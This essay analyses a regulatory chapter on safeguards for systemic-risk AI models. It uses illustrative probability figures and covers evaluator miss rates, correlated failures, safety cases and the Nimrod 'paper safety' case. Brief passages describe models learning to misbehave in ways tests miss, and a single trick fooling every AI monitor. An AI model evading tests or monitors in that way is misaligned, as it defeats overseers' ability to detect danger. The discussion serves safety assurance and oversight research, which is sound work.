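The chapter's safeguards depend largely on detecting dangerous capabilities. Every model in the systemic-risk class needs some safeguards, but only models that the provider places in a higher tier need the stronger ones. Most providers would therefore fall between the first and third rules. If the basic safeguards on a lower-tier model fail half the time against the missed capability, the chance of an unsafe release is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.015 = 0.04. The chapter also lets a provider release a model with a known dangerous capability if safeguards make the risk acceptable, so it doesn't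 require the rule that produces 0.005.

Providers must write Model Reports, assign clear responsibilities, keep records, monitor their models and report incidents whether or not a test finds anything. Samwald and colleagues explain in a recital that providers must track information before an incident occurs because, by the time a provider learns of one, the information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". Measure 9.1 also requires providers to look beyond their own data, for instance to police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. These sources can reveal a capability that the provider's evaluators never tested for.

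Such duties do little to prevent an unsafe release, but they can shorten the time an unsafe model stays available. If monitoring reveals half of the unsafe releases before serious harm occurs, and the provider can then restrict the model, the 0.04 falls to 0.02. If people have already downloaded the parameters, the figure stays close to 0.04.

Even these duties aren't fully independent of the tests. A report's detail should match the risk, so a provider that underestimates a model's risk may also write less about it. Monitoring has a related limit. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that developers may propose to watch for novel attacks after release because they can't test for them beforehand. But it is hard to be confident that monitoring will detect attacks when nobody knows what they look like.

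### The safety margin, outside evaluators and the similarly safe route

Three of the chapter's provisions change how often a dangerous capability goes unnoticed. The table applies invented miss rates to the first rule, under which the provider adds safeguards only after detecting such a capability.

| Situation | Capabilities missed | Chance of unsafe release |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 0.065 |
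| A safety margin moves borderline models up a tier | 10% | 0.038 |
| Outside evaluators also miss 25%, independently | 6.25% | 0.031 |
| Outside evaluators miss 60% of what the provider missed | 15% | 0.047 |
| Similarly safe route, with the same 20% chance of danger | 40% | 0.092 |
| Similarly safe route, with a 5% chance of danger | 40% | 0.023 |

The safety margin works by counting some uncertain results as detections, so some harmless models also get safeguards. If a provider sets the margin so low that no model changes tier, the figure stays at 0.065.

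Outside evaluators help most when they make different mistakes from the provider. An outsider who misses 40% of dangerous capabilities, independently of the provider, would reduce the joint miss rate to 10%, compared with 15% for a more skilled outsider who tends to miss the same capabilities as the provider. Outside testing can increase the risk if the provider relies on it too much. For example, if the provider cuts back its own tests and misses 50% of dangerous capabilities, and the outsiders miss 60% of those, the joint miss rate is 30% and the chance of an unsafe release rises to 0.074.

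The similarly safe route replaces much of the testing with a short comparison, assumed in the table to miss 40% of dangerous capabilities. That may be acceptable for a model that closely resembles a safe one, because it is less likely to be dangerous. With these figures, the route is riskier than full testing of an ordinary model if the new model's chance of being dangerous is above about 14%. If the provider's tests missed a capability in the reference model, a comparison using the same kind of test will probably miss it in the new one too. The route also removes the outside evaluators, so monitoring or an incident report may have to reveal the mistake.

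### Failures with a common cause

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail together. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of these conditions affect several techniques, although they also found notable differences. One condition is that a company won't accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less useful product. Another is a sudden jump in capabilities. Either could affect several of the chapter's duties at once. A company in a hurry may shorten its tests, loosen a filter that annoys customers and assign too few people to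 monitoring. After a sudden jump, its tests may be too easy, its filters out of date and its forecast of the next tier too late.

The study was theoretical and didn't cover capability tests, monitoring or governance. It describes these as promising additions to a layered defence because they differ from the techniques it analysed. This supports the chapter's combination of different kinds of duty, provided they don't all rely on the same assumptions.

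Safeguards can also interfere with tests directly. Measure 7.3 requires providers to describe the limits of their safety mitigations, such as when training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. The model might learn to misbehave in ways the tests don't detect, rather than learn to behave well. The provider would then record a better test result and a successful safeguard, both wrong because the tests missed the misbehaviour.

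Checks can also fail together because AI models perform them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program. The versions shared a substantial number of failures. The paper also cites evidence that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as capability rises, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. A provider that uses one family of models to write its tests, grade the answers and filter the outputs may therefore have far less protection than three independent checks would provide.

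Barrett and colleagues' own method has a similar weakness. They had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play 50 experts and estimate the likelihood of various problems with a safety argument. The method gave a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their tasks under pressure, and ten repetitions varied by only about four percentage points. The method had done well on 100 general forecasting questions, but the close agreement between repetitions is weak evidence of accuracy because the same model played every expert.

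*Safety Cases (2024)* recommends a partial remedy for systems in which several AI models check one another. Developers would list the reasons the models might fail together, such as a single trick that fools every monitor, and show that each is unlikely. The chapter doesn't explicitly require such a list for tests and safeguards, but a provider could include one in its Model Report, among the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

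### Safety cases and complete paperwork

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted it. The Model Report is similar because the provider has to argue that the risks are acceptable and supply the evidence.

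The more components an argument depends on, the more confidence each one needs. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each gives about 70% confidence in the conclusion, and reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% in each. A Model Report in which every section looks fairly convincing may therefore support its conclusion much less strongly than a reader would expect.

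The calculation changes if separate arguments can each support the conclusion alone. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies such arguments for software. Two of them might justify more confidence than either one. For instance, a provider could argue that its model can't help with an attack and that its filters would stop the attack anyway. But if both arguments rely on the same guess about what attackers will try, a wrong guess defeats both.

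The people who write the argument also have a reason to want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and warn that developers might unintentionally choose test tasks that are less likely to bring out a dangerous ability. The problem is worse if the same team runs the test and writes the justification, because nobody who doubts the task will review the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning critics inside the team, elsewhere in the company and outside it to look for flaws in the argument. In one case they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

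The chapter separates some of these roles, but the assurance role in Measure 8.1 concerns whether the company's processes are adequate. The chapter doesn't specifically assign anyone to challenge the argument in the Model Report before release.

The loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 shows what can happen when people treat complete safety paperwork as proof that a system is safe. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. According to *The Nimrod Review*, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's findings that the work took almost four years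 and cost more than £400,000, and that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, later called the result "paper safety". In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed among its causes exercises done only for compliance, audits that looked only at process, and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe. Some of this could happen under the chapter. An auditor could confirm that a provider followed its procedures without asking whether the test was any good. The rule that accepts models from before July 2025 as references also encourages providers to treat long use as proof of safety. Appointing an outsider isn't enough to prevent these problems, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser.

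Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for advanced AI often have a related fault. Developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong, whereas safety cases in aviation also rely on engineering decisions made throughout development. The chapter partly avoids this fault because it requires providers to assess risks during training and keep their reports up to date after release. But the full assessment is compulsory only from release, when changing the training data or the design is most expensive.

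British safety regulation also requires companies to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A similar rule for AI providers would make safeguards less dependent on detection. A provider would have to add a cheap, effective filter even if its model had scored just below a tier, whereas under the chapter it could argue that the risk was already acceptable.

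### The argument that the combination reconciles the two approaches

One possible defence of the chapter is that a provider must determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds, and must allow for weak tests when it does so. Failing to find a capability is therefore not enough to justify proceeding. If the provider can't tell whether the model has the capability, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

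Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already treated doubt as enough reason to add safeguards against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that these precautions included stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A provider that adds safeguards when in doubt moves from the first rule in the example towards the third, and the chance of an unsafe release falls from 0.065 towards 0.02.

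Standing duties then bring in evidence from people who had no part in the tests, such as customers, police and security researchers. If they discover a missed capability, the provider has to investigate the cause, update its Model Report and decide again whether the risk is acceptable. The discovery can stop the model, whereas under a list of good qualities alone it might only be recorded. The provider can also correct the test before using it on the next model.

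This argument is strongest for harms that start small and leave traces, such as many kinds of cyberattack. It is much weaker for a biological attack, because the attack itself might be the first clear sign of the missed capability.

### The argument that it inherits both weaknesses

A critic could answer that one company's assumptions affect every part of this process. Suppose a provider assumes that only lone beginners will try to misuse its model. It then tests the model with simple tools, defines its tiers by what beginners could achieve, checks its filters against crude attacks and searches its logs for similar attacks. If the assumption is wrong, it weakens the testing, the tiers, the safeguards and the monitoring. The Model Report would still describe all four consistently, which might make it more convincing.

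The safeguards that a tier triggers may also be vague. Stelling and colleagues judge companies against a standard with two measurable thresholds. When a risk indicator reaches the first, a safeguard must reach the second. The chapter requires the tiers to be measurable but asks the Framework for only a "high-level description" of the safeguards. If the tests miss a capability, the stronger safeguards never start, and even if the tests find it, the provider can still claim to have "appropriate" safeguards that nobody can measure in advance.

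Company practice gives this argument some support. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, which tests are most likely to miss. The companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. These findings concern public documents that predate the chapter's enforcement, and signatories must now include open-ended testing.

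If the provider in the numerical example withholds every model in which it detects the capability, adding safeguards to the others can't by itself increase the chance of an unsafe release. Even if the safeguards failed every time the tests did, that chance would be 0.05, the same as without them. The extra duties could do harm only by changing how people behave, for instance by taking evaluators away from testing to write reports, or by convincing managers that a complete file proves the model is safe.

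Suppose this raises the tests' miss rate from 25% to 40%, and safeguards fail in 60% of the missed cases. The chance of an unsafe release is then 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.048, so the extra duties have achieved almost nothing. With the original 25% miss rate, the chance would be 0.03. The dispute therefore depends partly on facts the AI Office could investigate, such as how much time evaluators spend on reports and how often monitoring reveals something the tests missed.
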